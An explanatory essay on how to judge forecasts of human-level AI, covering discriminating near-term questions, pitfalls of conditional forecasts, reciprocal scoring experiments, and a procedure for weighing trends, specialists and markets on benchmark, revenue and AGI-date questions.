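### Getting feedback before the date arrives

Forecasters of human-level AI can't wait for the outcome, so researchers look for something they can score earlier.

The simplest method is to find a near-term question whose answer depends on who is right about a long-term one. Suppose one camp gives human-level AI by 2035 an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. A reader who trusts them equally would estimate 50%. Both camps then forecast whether AI will manage a small firm's accounts unaided for all of 2028, and the first gives it 80% while the second gives it 30%.

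1. If AI manages it, the reader's trust in the optimistic camp rises from 50% to 73%, and the forecast for 2035 rises to 64%.
2. If it fails, the reader's trust in that camp falls to 22%, and the forecast for 2035 falls to 33%.

If both camps had said 55% for 2028, the result would have taught the reader nothing about their dispute. Many popular near-term questions about AI have this problem. The AI Futures Project recently gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, drawing on METR's findings about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long AI timelines mostly dispute a different step. They think AI may well automate AI research but then get stuck, because progress in other fields requires data that is slow to collect.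 Evidence of faster AI research shouldn't change their minds. A question about a field where data is slow to collect, such as clinical medicine, would test their view better.

Conditional forecasts look like another shortcut. A forecaster says how likely human-level AI is by 2040 if governments pause large training runs in 2028, and how likely it is if they don't. The difference between the two numbers looks like the effect of a pause, but it can have the wrong sign. Here is an invented example:

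| | If AI progress is fast (50% likely) | If AI progress is slow (50% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause in 2028 | 40% | 5% |
| Human-level AI by 2040 without a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Human-level AI by 2040 with a pause | 70% | 10% |

A pause lowers the chance by 10 points in either case. But an honest forecaster should say 63% if there is a pause and 43% if there isn't, because a pause would be a sign that AI was advancing fast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when deaths are high. The paper recommends asking for a forecast that assumes the policy starts immediately and all else stays equal.

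Nobody can look up the answer to such a question, since only one of the two worlds ever happens. AI systems may help, but Alexander reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on a copy of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

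Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters against one another. Organisers put people with good records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If I expect the other group to work hard and look for the truth, my best guess at its median is my own best estimate. The method works for questions that settle in 2100 as well as for those that settle next week.

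Researchers recruited 1,284 people online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly told some that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasts, others that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that a lottery would decide. The typical error, on a scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the people judged on accuracy, −0.52 for those judged against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored full ranges instead of single numbers, the people judged on accuracy did somewhat better than those judged against the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

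So reciprocal scoring makes people try nearly as hard as ordinary scoring does. But the questions settled within four weeks and concerned things that anyone could look up, so the test says little about forecasts of AI in 2045. The method also has weaknesses that Karger and colleagues discuss themselves:

- **Everyone may choose the same lazy answer.** If all the forecasters expect a quick guess from the rest, a quick guess wins. One person known to work hard can break this, and so can prizes for well-argued explanations.
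- **It discourages people from using private knowledge.** Someone who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other group hasn't seen it. Large groups help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- **Friends in opposite groups can agree on their answers.** Organisers can keep the membership secret or add more groups.

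The method has a more serious weakness for AI questions. If the other group shares a mistake, forecasters score better by making it too. A forecaster in 2022 who saw that language models were about to improve sharply would have scored better by predicting the superforecasters' low numbers. The method keeps people careful about distant questions, but it can't correct an error that a whole field shares.

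Skill at predicting colleagues' answers is also weak evidence of who is right. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have conscious experience, scored participants on how well they predicted their own group's answers. The researchers compared those scores with about 50 other answers and found four significant correlations, when chance alone would produce two or three. The only pattern was that better predictors expected faster growth once such computers exist.

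### Do good short-range forecasters see further?

If accurate benchmark forecasts were a sign of accurate AI timelines, a reader could choose people by their benchmark forecasts and then adopt their timelines. The main evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It sorted the participants of the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their views on long-term risks, including AI risk. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

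The result has two possible explanations. Good short-range forecasters may disagree about the long run, which fits Sempere's example and the AI Digest survey, where people with short and long AI timelines were about equally accurate a year ahead. Or 38 questions may measure skill too roughly to reveal a link that exists. Either way, a reader can't use today's scores to pick a view of 2100. Because nobody knows what will happen by then, the study could only compare short-range accuracy with long-range opinions. The closest evidence on long-range accuracy is the 25-year record from world politics, in which specialists kept an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

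More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, a reader who had trusted both groups equally would move to 90% in favour of the experts, but if he hasn't, that reader would move only to 52% in favour of the superforecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that the gains from better forecasting may not extend beyond one to five years.

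### Choosing a source

1. **Write down what would settle the question, who decides, and when.** Discard any forecast of a different event.
2. **Look for a measured series of the same quantity.** If there is one, extend it, and use the result as the starting point.
3. **Ask specialists why the trend might break,** and check whether the test has faults or the labs have reasons to stop using it.
4. **Compare the result with proven forecasters, and with a market if it is busy.** If a $100 bet would move the price by several cents, ignore the price.
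5. **Widen the range** by as much as earlier forecasts of the same kind have needed.
6. **If there is no series and no near date, don't settle for one number.** Record the main views, and look for near-term questions that divide them.

**A benchmark score next year.** The trend is the best source for this question. Specialists come next, because they may hear of a new method before it affects the scores. Suppose the best score was 20% a year ago and is 40% now. The odds rose 2.7 times, from 0.25 to 0.67, and the same rise again would give odds of 1.8, or a score of 64%. If a tenth of the problems are faulty, the same calculation on the other 90% gives an overall score of about 62%. Faulty problems therefore matter little in the middle of the scale, but they would matter a lot near the top. If the odds rise only by half, the score will be 50%, and if they rise eightfold, as they did on Cybench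 in 2025, it will be 84%.

**Lab revenue next year.** OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion of annualised revenue in July 2026. By the end of 2027, that would reach about $270 billion if it doubled every year, about $470 billion if it tripled, and more than $900 billion if it kept growing almost fivefold, as it did in 2025. Choosing between these rates requires judgement about when growth will slow. That is an ordinary business question, so proven forecasters should be more useful here than on benchmarks. Even so, their past forecasts have been too low. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

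In 2025, the volunteers' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result only 58% of the time. Assuming a bell curve, those ranges would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. If a good panel gives an 80% range of $250 billion to $600 billion, widening it by that factor on a logarithmic scale gives roughly $190 billion to $780 billion. This correction is rough because it rests on a single year's surprise.

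**The date of human-level AI.** Here the procedure skips from the first step to the last, because the sources forecast different events, no series measures the milestone itself, and no record shows who is good at such questions. Extending a METR trend gives a date for long software tasks, but the reader must still judge how much other work would follow. Specialists can explain what that depends on, and superforecasters can check whether the probabilities fit together, but neither has earned as much trust as a polling average a week before an election. The reader with the two camps above should give a probability near 50% for 2035, and expect to change it to about 64% or 33% once 2028 is over.
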